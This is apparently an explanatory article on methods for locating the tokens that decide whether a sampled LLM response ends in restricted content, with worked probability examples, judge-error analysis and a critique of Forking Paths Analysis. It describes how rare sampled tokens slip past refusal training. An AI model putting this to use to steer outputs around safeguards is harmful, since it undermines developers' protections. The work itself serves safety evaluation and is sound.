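# Finding the tokens that decide whether a sampled response ends in restricted content

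## How a sampled response can turn on one token

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Most systems choose each token at random, with some tokens far more likely than others, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and content that the developers want the model to withhold on another. Sometimes a single token makes the difference. To find it, a researcher cuts off a response at different points, has the model finish it many times from each point, and counts how often the finished text contains the withheld content. A token is a candidate if the count changes sharply when that token is included.

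The idea that one token can redirect a response comes from work on reasoning and storytelling. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story that opens with a man waking up in either a hotel or a spaceship. The rest of the story has to fit whichever word is sampled. The experiments used GPT-3.5 on reasoning problems, question answering and short stories. None of the tasks concerned restricted content, so whether the results apply to refusals needs to be tested.

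### From next-token probabilities to outcomes

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives vocabulary size as on the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

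Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature gives the most likely token more of the probability, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. For example, if two possible tokens have probabilities 0.97 and 0.03, these become about 0.85 and 0.15 at T = 2, while at T = 0.5 the less likely token falls below 0.001. Greedy decoding is the limiting case as T approaches 0, in which the system takes the most probable token at every step to produce the greedy response. This need not be the most probable response overall, because a likely first token can lead into text with many possible wordings, each with a small probability.

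*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of 91 greedy refusals by the model Qwen2.5 on a set of harmful prompts began with the same few words of apology. When the researchers sampled at a temperature of 2 on prompts that drew a greedy refusal, 43% of the samples diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening, while the others were refusals in different words. A response can therefore depart from the usual opening without producing restricted content, and only the finished response shows whether it contains any.

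A prefix is the prompt plus the response tokens generated so far. A rollout is one completion that the model samples from a given prefix. A restricted outcome is a finished response that a stated rule or judge labels as containing content the model should withhold. The judge can be a classifier, another language model or a person.

The prefix contains everything the next draw depends on, so Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, treat generation as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. The states are prefixes, and the transition probabilities are the next-token probabilities. A researcher can therefore stop a response anywhere and resume it. If the sampling settings are the same, a rollout from a saved prefix has the same distribution as the rest of a response that reached that prefix unaided.

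The outcome probability, V, is the probability that a response continued from a given prefix ends in the restricted outcome. For a finished response, V is 1 or 0, depending on the judge's label. Before any response token is sampled, V is what *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls query-risk. V is defined for a particular model, temperature and judge, and changing any of them can change its value at every prefix.

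### The averaging identity

Every rollout from a prefix has to begin with some token. Sort the rollouts by that token, and the outcome probability at the prefix becomes an average over the groups:

V(prefix) = Σ p(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token)

V at a prefix is the average of V over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This equation doesn't depend on any property of language or neural networks. It requires only that the weights be the probabilities used during sampling, after temperature is applied, and that V on both sides assume the same sampling settings. Bigelow and colleagues also build their outcome distributions by averaging over the alternatives at a position.

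If we apply the identity repeatedly to each V on the right, we eventually reach finished responses, where V is 1 or 0. V at the prompt is therefore the total probability of all the restricted responses the model could give. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so researchers can't list them all and instead estimate V from rollouts or a pruned tree of likely continuations.

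The jump at a token is V after the token minus V before it. V before the token is the average of V over the possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the jumps at any prefix average to zero under the same weights. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for a general reward. Falls at other tokens must therefore balance a large rise at one token, but a fall can be small if its token is common. With refusals, a common token usually lowers V slightly and a rare one raises it a great deal.

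The same averaging limits how far one token can raise V. A token's contribution to the average cannot exceed the average itself, so V after a token is at most V before it divided by the token's probability. The lift of a token is V after it divided by V before it, so a token with a lift of 30 can have a probability of at most one in thirty. A token that the model samples half the time can at most double V. If V is tiny after a prefix, no common next token can make the restricted outcome likely.

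The jumps over a whole response add up to the final label minus V at the start. This sum is 1 − V for a response that ends in restricted content and −V for any other. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) states the result for maths problems, where the outcome is whether the answer is correct, but it holds for any outcome with two values. The climb on a restricted response might come in one step or in hundreds of tiny ones, and the total would be the same. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) sketches an abrupt climb for a model that gives a toxic reply to a request for a joke, with schematic rather than measured values of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 1 along the reply.

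*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) provides some measured evidence for abrupt changes, based on sampling up to a thousand rollouts per position on multiple-choice questions. Most of the apparent movement in the outcome probabilities was sampling noise. With enough rollouts, the curves were smooth nearly everywhere and changed sharply at a few points.

The jumps in V average to zero over all the responses the model might sample, but not over a collection chosen because they ended in restricted content. Among restricted responses, the expected jump at a prefix is zero or positive, as a step in Zhao and colleagues' proof implies, because V ends at 1 on those responses. Someone who collects only restricted responses will therefore see V rise along them whether or not any single token was decisive.

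### One token, worked through

Suppose a prompt leaves the model with two possible first tokens. One opens a refusal. It has probability 0.97, and after it V is 0.001, since the model very occasionally reverses itself later on. The other token has probability 0.03, and V after it is 0.6. The identity gives V at the start:

0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.00097 + 0.018 ≈ 0.019

| First token | Probability | V after it | Jump | Lift | Share of restricted responses |
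|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a refusal | 0.97 | 0.001 | −0.018 | 0.05 | 5% |
| The alternative | 0.03 | 0.6 | +0.581 | 32 | 95% |

The last column divides each token's contribution by the total. For example, 0.018 out of 0.01897 is about 95%. This share equals the token's probability times its lift, so a token with a huge lift can still account for few restricted responses if the model almost never samples it. The jumps should balance when weighted by probability, and they do, since 0.03 × 0.581 and 0.97 × 0.018 are both about 0.017.

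Greedy decoding takes the first row, and so long as the refusal carries through, the greedy response is a refusal however many times anyone runs it. Sampling gives a restricted response about once in 53 attempts. If the temperature rose to 2 and changed nothing except this first draw, the alternative would have probability 0.15 and V at the start would be about 0.09. (In practice the later draws would change too, in a direction the example cannot supply.)

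Of the responses that begin with the second token, 40% still end without restricted content. Most of the risk comes from responses that begin with that token, but later tokens determine which of them end in restricted content.

### Uncertain, alarming and decisive tokens

A sampled token is a forking token if replacing it with another token the model could have sampled would change the outcome distribution by more than a chosen threshold. With only two outcomes, restricted or not, this change is the difference in V. Thresholds vary between studies. *Forking Fast* compares neighbouring positions along a response and tries thresholds of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 on a distance that equals the difference in V when there are two outcomes. The 2024 paper compares alternative tokens at the same position, and its main summary uses a threshold of 0.6 on a different distance, which would correspond to a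 difference in V of about 0.42. The definition also needs a minimum probability for the alternative tokens. The 2024 experiments considered only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, which saves computation and is reasonable for reasoning problems but would have missed the 3% token in the example.

A jump is the change in V from before a token to after it, while a fork compares V after the token with V after a substitute. In the example, the refusing token has a jump of −0.018, too small to meet any of the thresholds above, but replacing it with the alternative changes V by 0.599. It is therefore a forking token, even though a plot of V along the greedy response would show almost no change there.

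Some papers instead use the term for tokens about which the model was uncertain. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" and uses a cut-off of 0.672, which separates the top fifth of a million sampled tokens from the rest. The first token of the example has an entropy of about 0.13, well below the cut-off.

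High entropy often reflects a choice between wordings. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example in which an entropy-based method selected a position where the candidates were "company" and "company's", and proposes testing substitutions with rollouts instead. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens served to plan the reasoning, but it sorted tokens by their function in the text and did not measure their effect on the answer.

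Uncertainty still matters for forks. Zhao and colleagues measure the importance of a position by the variance of V over the next token, which they express as the product of two factors. The fork probability is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ. The fork consequence is half the average squared difference in V between two draws that do differ. If the fork probability is close to zero, the variance is too, whatever the consequence. On maths problems with Qwen3-8B-Base, they found that the consequence was roughly flat across most of the entropy ranking and peaked about six times higher in the most uncertain 0.25% of tokens, so entropy was a useful guide on these problems.

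When the outcome is rare, even an important token can have a small variance. In the example, the fork probability is only 0.058 and the consequence is 0.179, which gives a variance of about 0.010. The variances summed over all positions in a response have an expected total of V(1 − V), with V taken at the start, which is 0.019 here. The first token therefore accounts for more than half of the expected total, even though the model was 97% sure of it.

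Alarming tokens are those that make the text look bad to a classifier. *FORGE* (2026), a method for repairing toxic behaviour, scores the response after each token and marks the first position where toxicity passes a threshold. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) removes or masks one token at a time in a finished response and labels a token toxic if the score drops enough without it. Both procedures rate existing text, whereas V concerns text still to come. V may have reached 0.9 several sentences before the first offensive word, while the response still reads as harmless. A refusal that names what it refuses may raise a classifier's score while V stays near zero. Deleting a word from a finished text also leaves the other words in place, but a model that had sampled a different word would have continued differently. *FORGE* does, however, generate new continuations later in its procedure.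 It first removes candidate tokens one at a time and rescores the text to find a position to repair, then substitutes other tokens there, has the model decode again and scores the results.

Tokens that change the outcome can look insignificant. In one arithmetic problem from the 2024 study, the leading final answer changed from $3,528 to $504 depending on whether the model opened a parenthesis at a certain point. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows three maths problems where two greedy continuations diverge at a comma, a full stop and the word "The", and only one of each pair reaches the right answer. The researchers had altered the model's internal activations to produce the second continuation, and they offer the cases as illustrations. Replacing a token and running the continuations can reliably identify such tokens, while inspecting the text or measuring the model's own uncertainty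 would not.

### Finding the jump and finding the response

Finding where V jumps along a given response requires estimating V at many prefixes, each from a limited number of rollouts, and distinguishing real changes from noise. The starting point is Forking Paths Analysis, the 2024 study's method of branching at every token of one chosen response, called the base path. The result describes only the prefixes on the base path and the alternatives one token away.

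The base path still has to be chosen. When restricted outcomes are common, a few samples are enough to find a response that contains the climb in V. When they are rare, the greedy response, though the obvious choice, is the wrong base path. In the example, V on the greedy response starts at 0.019 and soon falls. This problem arises in practice, since Angell and colleagues found restricted responses by repeated sampling on many prompts whose greedy responses were harmless. At a V of one in a million, plain sampling would need about a million responses to find a single case. Rare outcomes therefore require a way to find a response worth tracing and to know how much of the total probability it represents.

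## Scoring the outcome and estimating its probability from a prefix

To estimate V at a prefix, a researcher samples S rollouts from it, has a judge label each one, and divides the number of restricted responses by S. The labelling rule has to be set before any branching starts, because a change in the rule between positions would look like a change in the model's behaviour.

### Defining the outcome

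Scoring a response requires a threshold for how much help makes it restricted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) had human readers rate responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted level 3 and above as harmful. Level 3 covers responses with some relevant information but heavy caveats or missing steps. The readers assessed compliance rather than accuracy, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted. Angell and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a judge model fine-tuned to grade how much a response would help someone carry out the request, and counted only the top two of its five values. Incorrect or vague information lowers that grade. A hedged and partly wrong answer could therefore count as restricted under the first rule but not under the second, and V at the same prefix would differ.

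Toxicity is also different from restricted content, since a response can calmly and politely give instructions that the developers want withheld. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) scored responses with Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, and found that one model, DeepMath-Zero, had fairly low toxicity even though attacks on it often succeeded.

A yes/no label gives V directly. A graded score keeps the difference between partial and full compliance, but averaging can hide it. As *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* points out for toxicity, an average of 0.5 can come from responses that all score 0 or 1. The judge can also sort each rollout into one of several categories, such as refusal, harmless answer, restricted content or unfinished text. The categories' shares add up to one, and the averaging identity holds for each share. If V falls at a token, the other shares show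 which outcomes became more likely.

The judge should normally read the finished response. Fragments take less compute, and Kapoor and colleagues had a judge label fragments of only eight tokens when they searched trees of likely continuations. They also compared probabilities computed from labelled fragments with how often a second judge flagged full samples from the same prompts. The rank correlations were between 0.53 and 0.73 across four models, which is high enough to rank prompts but too low to measure a jump in probability. Judges may also read only part of a response. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, cut every response to its first 512 tokens before scoring it, so restricted content after that point could not affect the label.

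All the rollouts need the same temperature, system prompt and length limit. The limit should apply to the whole response. If each rollout may instead add 512 new tokens, one that starts at token 300 can run to token 812, which gives it more room for restricted content than a rollout from the beginning. V would then tend to rise along the response for that reason alone. The system prompt is part of the prefix, so it should keep exactly the same wording. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrases of a user's request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. They did not vary system prompts, but changes to those may matter as much.

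### Averaging a toxicity score along a response

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* proposes a way to find what it calls toxic forking points. At each prefix of one toxic response, the model generates several continuations, a classifier such as Perspective API scores each full text between 0 and 1, and the researcher averages the scores. The average should start near 0, since deployed models usually produce non-toxic text, and end near 1, because the finished response is toxic. The forking point is the place in the response where the average jumps.

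The schematic sequence 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 1 comes from this proposal. The paper gives no model, number of continuations or data for it, so the sequence is not evidence that a single token determines whether a response is toxic.

The paper applies the same estimator to real data in a case study of gender in love stories about a nurse. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 200 stories at temperature 1.0 from each of five starting points, plus one greedy story from each. Three judge models labelled the stories, and the researcher averaged the labels. The average score for a male nurse was 0.023 after a shared opening phrase and 0.867 when that opening continued with "his partner". A short phrase can change the outcome a lot, although the researcher supplied this one and it already indicated the gender.

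For restricted content, a compliance judge would have to replace the toxicity classifier. Keeping the individual scores would also help, because a rise in the average from 0.1 to 0.7 could mean that many more continuations are fully restricted, or that nearly all have become moderately bad. Applying a yes/no cut-off, chosen in advance, to each score separates the two cases.

### Sampling error and false jumps

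If V is the true probability at a prefix, the estimate from S independent rollouts has a standard error of

√(V(1 − V) / S)

The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is about 0.09 when S = 30 and V = 0.5. A jump is the difference between two such estimates, so it combines the errors of both and has a standard error of about 0.13. Estimates at two positions with the same V will therefore differ by more than 0.25 about one time in twenty. Reducing the standard error of a jump to 0.05, so that a jump of 0.10 is two standard errors from zero, takes 200 rollouts at each position. For a graded score between 0 and 1, replacing V with the average score in the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error.

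The formula breaks down when there are no hits, because it then gives an error of zero. In that case, we can instead find the largest V that would still produce no hits at least 5% of the time. The chance of no hits in S rollouts is (1 − V) to the power S, which for S = 30 falls to 5% when V is about 0.095. This upper limit is approximately 3/S, so 10,000 rollouts without a hit are still consistent with a V of 0.0003.

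For small V, the precision depends on the number of hits. It takes about 100 of them to bring the standard error down to a tenth of V. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per prompt as their reference, and when V is 0.001 that yields only about ten hits. The 95% interval around such an estimate runs from roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. (Their footnote prints the upper end ten times too small.)

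Testing many positions also produces false positives. If a researcher tests each of a response's 200 tokens for a jump at the 5% level and no jump is real, about ten will still pass. These false jumps can be large. With V at 0.5 throughout and 30 rollouts per position, the biggest of the 200 differences would typically be around 0.35 by chance. Neighbouring tests also share an estimate, so one unlucky batch of rollouts can produce a false rise followed immediately by a false fall. This fits the finding in *Forking Fast* that sampling noise caused most of the apparent movement.

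The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 200 positions, each must then pass at 0.00025. At 30 rollouts per position, that requires a difference of about 0.47, and most real jumps are smaller. It is usually better to use the first pass only to choose candidates, then draw several hundred new rollouts on both sides of each one. The old rollouts cannot confirm a candidate because the researcher chose it for looking extreme in those same rollouts. The first pass alone requires 6,000 responses.

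### When the judge errs more often than the outcome occurs

More rollouts reduce sampling error but do nothing about a judge that mislabels responses. Let *s* be the share of restricted responses that the judge flags and *f* the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The flagged share then settles at

sV + f(1 − V)

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 but never misses a restricted response. A million rollouts then contain 100 restricted responses, and the judge flags all of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones. About nine in ten flags are false positives, and the estimate of V is about eleven times the true value. Importance sampling would converge on the same inflated figure, because it also estimates how often the judge would flag the model's responses.

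If *s* and *f* are the same at every prefix, the measured jump is the true jump multiplied by (s − f), so judge error shrinks jumps but doesn't create them. It distorts lift more. If a token raises the true V from 0.0001 to 0.01, the lift is 100, but with the judge in the example, the measured V would rise from 0.0011 to 0.011, a lift of 10.

In practice, a judge's error rates can change from one prefix to the next, which can create a false jump in the estimate of V. Gao added one sentence of refusal to the start of restricted responses that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the rest unchanged. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, though two of these rates are based on only 47 and 16 responses. A classifier trained for the task reversed 0.4%. Suppose V is 0.10 both before and after a token that opens an apology. If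 a judge missed 83% of restricted responses with an apology and made no other mistakes, the estimate would fall to about 0.017 at that token. Such a judge would miss most responses that open with a refusal but go on to produce restricted content, which are of particular interest when tracing rare outcomes.

### How reliable harm judges are

Several recent studies have compared judges with human readers. *SARSteer* (2025) tested a language-model judge this way on 500 responses from models that take audio input, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) made the comparison on 270 responses. The second paper reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% of all 270 responses, which is about 13% of the harmless ones. The table presents the results in comparable terms, using some rates calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that the papers report.

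| Study | Judge | Harmless responses flagged | Restricted responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 16% | 3% |
| Gao | Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 35% |
| Gao | Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 83% |
| *SARSteer* | Language model | 14% | 2% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | Automated judge | 13% | 13% |

Four of the five judges flagged more than a tenth of the harmless responses, over a hundred times the rate in the worked example. The fifth flagged only 1%, but it also missed most of the restricted responses. Gao used small open models with prompts he had not tuned, so stronger judges may do better. The test sets also contained many restricted and borderline responses. Plain refusals are easier to label, so the false-positive rate on ordinary rollouts is probably much lower. But it has to be measured on those rollouts, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take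 about 3,000 harmless responses with no false positives.

Schwinn and colleagues tested judges on harder cases. They attacked four open models, kept only the responses that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5, and had people label 6,642 of them. Only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts, but this reading fits its report that the number of responses fell from the harmless end of the scale to the harmful end.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these responses. Because one judge had already flagged every response, the result is weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary refusals, but it applies directly to rare outcomes, where a researcher searches thousands of samples for the few that a judge flags. One of the attacks drew up to 10,000 samples per request, and its apparent success rate fell sharply once the researchers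 corrected for false positives. The correction also matters for Angell and colleagues, who used the same judge with nearly the same cut-off and acknowledge judge error as a limitation.

Agreement statistics can look better than this. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 between judges and people on final responses, in a balanced sample of 80. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. The judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers counselling dialogues, a judge agreed with people on 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Neither percentage agreement nor kappa gives the false-positive rate, and a sample of 80 is too small to establish a rate near 1 in 1,000.

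Reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Judges can disagree even on simple questions. In the nurse stories, when the model had only the prompt, one judge put the share with a female nurse at 0.60 and another put it at 0.86. Both judges read the same stories, so none of the gap was sampling error, which would have been about 0.03.

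### Checking the hits

When restricted outcomes are rare, people can read every flagged response. In the worked example, that means reading about 1,100 responses out of a million, which removes nearly all the false positives. They should read each one to the end. In Gao's audit of 80 responses, two annotators disagreed on five, twice because a refusal at the start had misled one of them.

Gao, like Schwinn and colleagues, also recommends multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on how common the outcome is, so a benchmark figure does not apply to rollouts where the outcome is much rarer or more common. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 on Gao's data, where about 45% of responses were harmful. With the same error rates and a V of 1 in 10,000, only about one flag in 1,600 would be correct. Precision therefore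 has to be measured on the rollouts being scored, which again means reading flagged responses.

A second judge can reduce the number of flagged responses that people need to read, but they still need to read those that remain, because judges often make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues selected responses that all the other judges had got wrong and found that the remaining judge usually got them wrong too, with an accuracy of 17% in one case. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. If two judges each had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would flag only about one harmless response in a million. If the second judge instead repeated half of the first one's mistakes, 500 false hits would remain beside the 100 real ones. Schwinn and colleagues also advise collecting several flagged responses for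 a request before concluding that the model produces harmful content, since a single flag may well be false.

None of these checks recovers a restricted response that the judge never flagged. Reading a random sample of the unflagged responses helps little when V is tiny, because finding no misses in 3,000 of them is still consistent with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the true rate in the example. For rare outcomes, it is safer to set the judge's threshold low and have people remove the additional false alarms. Any extra reading is best spent on responses that scored just below the threshold.

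## Branching at every token of one response

Forking Paths Analysis estimates the probability of each outcome at every position in one response, and after each likely token the model could have sampled there instead. Bigelow and colleagues posted it as a preprint in December 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The method needs only an interface that returns text and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, not the model's weights.

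### The branches and the two distributions

The analysis starts from a base path, usually the greedy response. At each position, the researcher takes every other token whose next-token probability is above a minimum, appends each one separately to the preceding tokens of the base path, and has the model complete the response several times. The researcher does the same with the base path's own token. A judge then labels every completed response. In the original experiments, the judge was a second language model that extracted the final answer.

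Suppose the base path has 150 tokens, and an average of 1.5 tokens per position pass the minimum. With 30 rollouts after each, the analysis needs 150 × 1.5 × 30 = 6,750 rollouts and as many labels. Rollouts from late positions are short, so the total is roughly half a million generated tokens. The model also has to read the prompt and prefix before each rollout, unless the system caches that computation. A longer response has more branching positions and longer rollouts, so a response four times as long requires about sixteen times as many generated tokens.

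The labels give two kinds of distribution. The first, o_t,w, is the distribution of outcomes when the response follows the base path up to position t and then continues with token w. The second, o_t, is the distribution before the model has sampled any token at position t. It is an average over the possible tokens:

o_t = Σ p(w | prefix) × o_t,w

For a multiple-choice question, each distribution gives the shares of rollouts that end in A, B, C or D. With only two outcomes, restricted or not, a single number describes the distribution. In that case, o_t is V at the prefix, o_t,w is V after token w, and the equation is the averaging identity.

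The weights restore the model's own proportions, since the researcher runs as many rollouts after a 10% token as after a 90% one. Forcing each token in turn also reduces noise. For example, a prefix might have two possible tokens, each with probability 0.5, where V is 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. Sixty ordinary rollouts from the prefix estimate V with a standard error of 0.065. Running thirty rollouts after each token reduces the standard error to 0.039, because chance no longer affects how many rollouts take each branch.

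The method estimates V twice at most prefixes. The response through the base token at position t is also the prefix at position t + 1, so o_t,w for that token should agree with o_t+1 apart from sampling error. A researcher can pool the two estimates or compare them. The rollouts behind o_t,w can sample any token at position t + 1, whereas those behind o_t+1 start only with tokens that passed the minimum probability, so a consistent gap would show that the minimum has excluded important tokens.

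### Weighting completions by their probability

The preprint's formula for o_t,w multiplies the label of each sampled completion by that completion's probability, and Bigelow and colleagues kept this weighting in the published version. The weighting would be correct in a sum over every possible completion. But sampled completions already appear in proportion to their probability, so weighting them counts the probability twice. The correct estimate is the share of rollouts with each label, as in the estimate of V described earlier.

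The weighted shares do not add up to one unless they are rescaled, and the rescaled shares converge on the outcomes of a different process, which samples each completion in proportion to the square of its probability. That process favours short, stereotyped text, and refusals are often both. Suppose that 20 of 30 rollouts are refusals of 20 tokens, the other ten are restricted responses of 200 tokens, and the typical token in either has a probability of 0.8. Counting the rollouts gives a V of 0.33. But each refusal has a probability of about 0.01 and each restricted response about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so the weighted estimate of V is below 10⁻¹⁷. Even if all the completions were equally long, their probabilities could differ by several orders of magnitude, and one or two of the 30 rollouts could determine the estimate.

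The published text describes the experimental results as weighted in this way, but the code seems to have counted each completion equally. In two examples, the distribution at the first token matched a histogram of 300 complete responses, which would be unlikely if a few completions carried most of the weight. *Forking Fast* also mentions the weighting, but Bigelow and colleagues found there that the noise between repeated estimates stayed within 2% of what equal counting predicts. A reimplementation should weight the branches by the probability of the forced token and count each completion once.

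### Testing for sudden changes

The first of the method's two statistical tests looks for positions where o_t changes abruptly along the base path. With several possible answers, o_t is a set of curves, and few tools can find change points in several curves at once. Bigelow and colleagues therefore reduced it to one number per position:

y_t = distance between o_0 and o_t

They used the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two distributions. With two outcomes, this equals √2 times the absolute change in V since the start. The reduction loses information, since a rise in V and an equal fall give the same y_t. If V moved from 0.1 below its starting value to 0.1 above it in a single step, y_t would not change. A study of restricted outcomes can avoid this problem by analysing V directly, which is already a single curve.

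A Bayesian change point model then divides the curve into segments. Within each segment it fits a straight line, so the outcome probabilities can stay level or drift slowly, and the boundaries between segments are the abrupt changes. The model assigns a probability to each possible number of change points and to a change at each position. Bigelow and colleagues counted a response as having a change point when

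P(at least one change point | data) / P(no change point | data) > 9

In other words, the model's probability of at least one change point had to exceed 90%. The paper calls the ratio a Bayes factor, but strictly it is the posterior odds, which also depend on the prior probability of a change point. The two are equal only if the prior odds are even.

At first, the test produced many false positives on flat curves. The software rescales each curve before fitting it, which can make tiny fluctuations look like large steps. To counter this, the researchers adjusted the model's noise setting by hand and added random noise with a variance of 0.03 to y_t. They also tried other distance measures and kept the one whose results best matched their impression of where the curves changed. The number of change points therefore depends partly on the researchers' visual judgment.

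These settings are unsuitable for rare outcomes. A variance of 0.03 means a standard deviation of about 0.17 in y_t, or 0.12 in V. If a token raised V from 0.0001 to 0.01, the added noise would be twelve times as large as the jump.

### Tokens the response did not take

A curve along the base path can miss a fork at a token the model didn't sample. If an unsampled token with a 5% probability would reverse the outcome, it has little effect on the average before that position and none on the curve after it. The second test looks for such tokens with survival analysis, a method from medical statistics for estimating the time until an event. Here the event is a switch to a token that substantially changes the outcome distribution.

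The hazard at position t, written h(t), is the total probability of the alternatives whose distribution o_t,w differs from that of the base token by more than a threshold. The survival rate is the chance of getting past every position so far without such a switch. The standard formula multiplies the chances of surviving each one:

survival(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The preprint instead gives one minus the product of the hazards, and Bigelow and colleagues left this unchanged in the published version. The two formulas agree at the first position and then move in opposite directions. If the hazard is 0.1 at each position, the standard survival rate falls from 0.9 to 0.81 at the second position, while the printed formula rises from 0.9 to 0.99. A single position with zero hazard would set the printed value to 1 for the rest of the response. The paper's plots show survival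 falling along the response, and its averages lie between 0.13 and 0.33, so the calculations probably used the standard formula.

Even with the correct formula, the survival rate differs slightly from the chance that a sampled response avoids every fork, because it assumes that the response returns to the base path after every harmless substitution. In real sampling, a harmless change of wording often takes the response off the base path, and the hazards measured on that path no longer apply to the new text. The survival rate also falls with length when the hazard per token stays the same, so a low rate may be due to a long response.

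The two tests can disagree about the same response. Across the experiments, Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of change points and the final survival rate. In the earlier worked example, the refusing token is a fork but barely changes V, so only the survival analysis could detect it. The hazard at that token would be 0.03 if the analysis included the 3% alternative.

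### The experiments on GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues tested the method on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that completes text, and used Gemini 1.5 Flash to extract the answers. They used seven tasks, most with 30 items. HotpotQA apparently had about 54, since they drew about 18 from each of three difficulty levels. At each position, they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and ran 30 rollouts after each token. One base path required about a million tokens and cost about $2 at the time, and the whole experiment cost about $500.

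| Task | What the model had to do | Items with a change point | Mean final survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve maths problems with open answers | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
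| HotpotQA | Answer questions by combining facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The samples are small, so the 43% for MMLU (13 of 30 items) has a 95% interval of about 25% to 63%. The model detected no change points in the 30 CoinFlip items, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 10%. In items with no detected change point, the answer was usually settled from the start.

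In one HotpotQA item, which required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972, the outcome distribution changed abruptly well before the final answer. Up to token 34, the most common final answer among the rollouts was Robin Tunney, the correct answer. At that token the greedy response named Mia Sara instead, and nearly all later rollouts gave her as the answer. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" at the same position produced a completely different outcome distribution. The greedy response made another false claim in its next step, but the answer was already settled by then.

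The same item shows that measuring uncertainty at the end of a response can be misleading. When the researchers appended a request for the final answer to the finished greedy response, the model's probability for that response's answer was close to 100%. When they sampled 300 complete responses from the beginning, the answers varied far more, and the most common was the correct one, which the greedy response had not reached.

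Other change points are less informative. In many LastLetter items, the distribution remained uncertain until the response began to spell out the answer. Any measure of the final outcome has to become certain by the time the text states it, so a change there may show only where the answer appears. A physics problem from MMLU falls between the two cases. The response set up an equation whose solution was 8.9, then gave the answer as 9.8. The model's probability was 54% for the digit 9 and 29% for the digit 8, and the distribution collapsed once the response specified the answer. For restricted content, a comparable late change would occur at the first token of the withheld information, perhaps long after an earlier token had made that information likely.

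The survival results are harder to interpret, most clearly for CoinFlip. The researchers describe it as particularly easy for GPT-3.5 and conclude that the model's answer was fixed from the start. Yet the average survival rate was only 0.20, which implies an 80% chance of a switch to a substantially different outcome distribution. Both findings can be true. If 31 positions each had an alternative token with a 5% probability that reversed the answer, survival would fall to about 0.20, while each alternative would lower the average certainty at its position by only about 0.05. But 31 decisive alternatives is a lot for a response of around a hundred tokens to an easy question. Some of the measured hazards may instead come from errors in extracting answers. If the code did weight completions by their probability, one unusual rollout could also have made a harmless alternative look like a fork.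 The change point results are easier to trust because the paper illustrates several of them with tokens whose effect on the answer makes sense.

Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether change points were simply places where the model had chosen an improbable token. They found that change points were slightly correlated with higher token probability, and many of the clearest ones fell on high-probability tokens. But they checked only greedy base paths, where every token is the most probable one available, so the result provides no evidence about what happens when an unlikely token is sampled.

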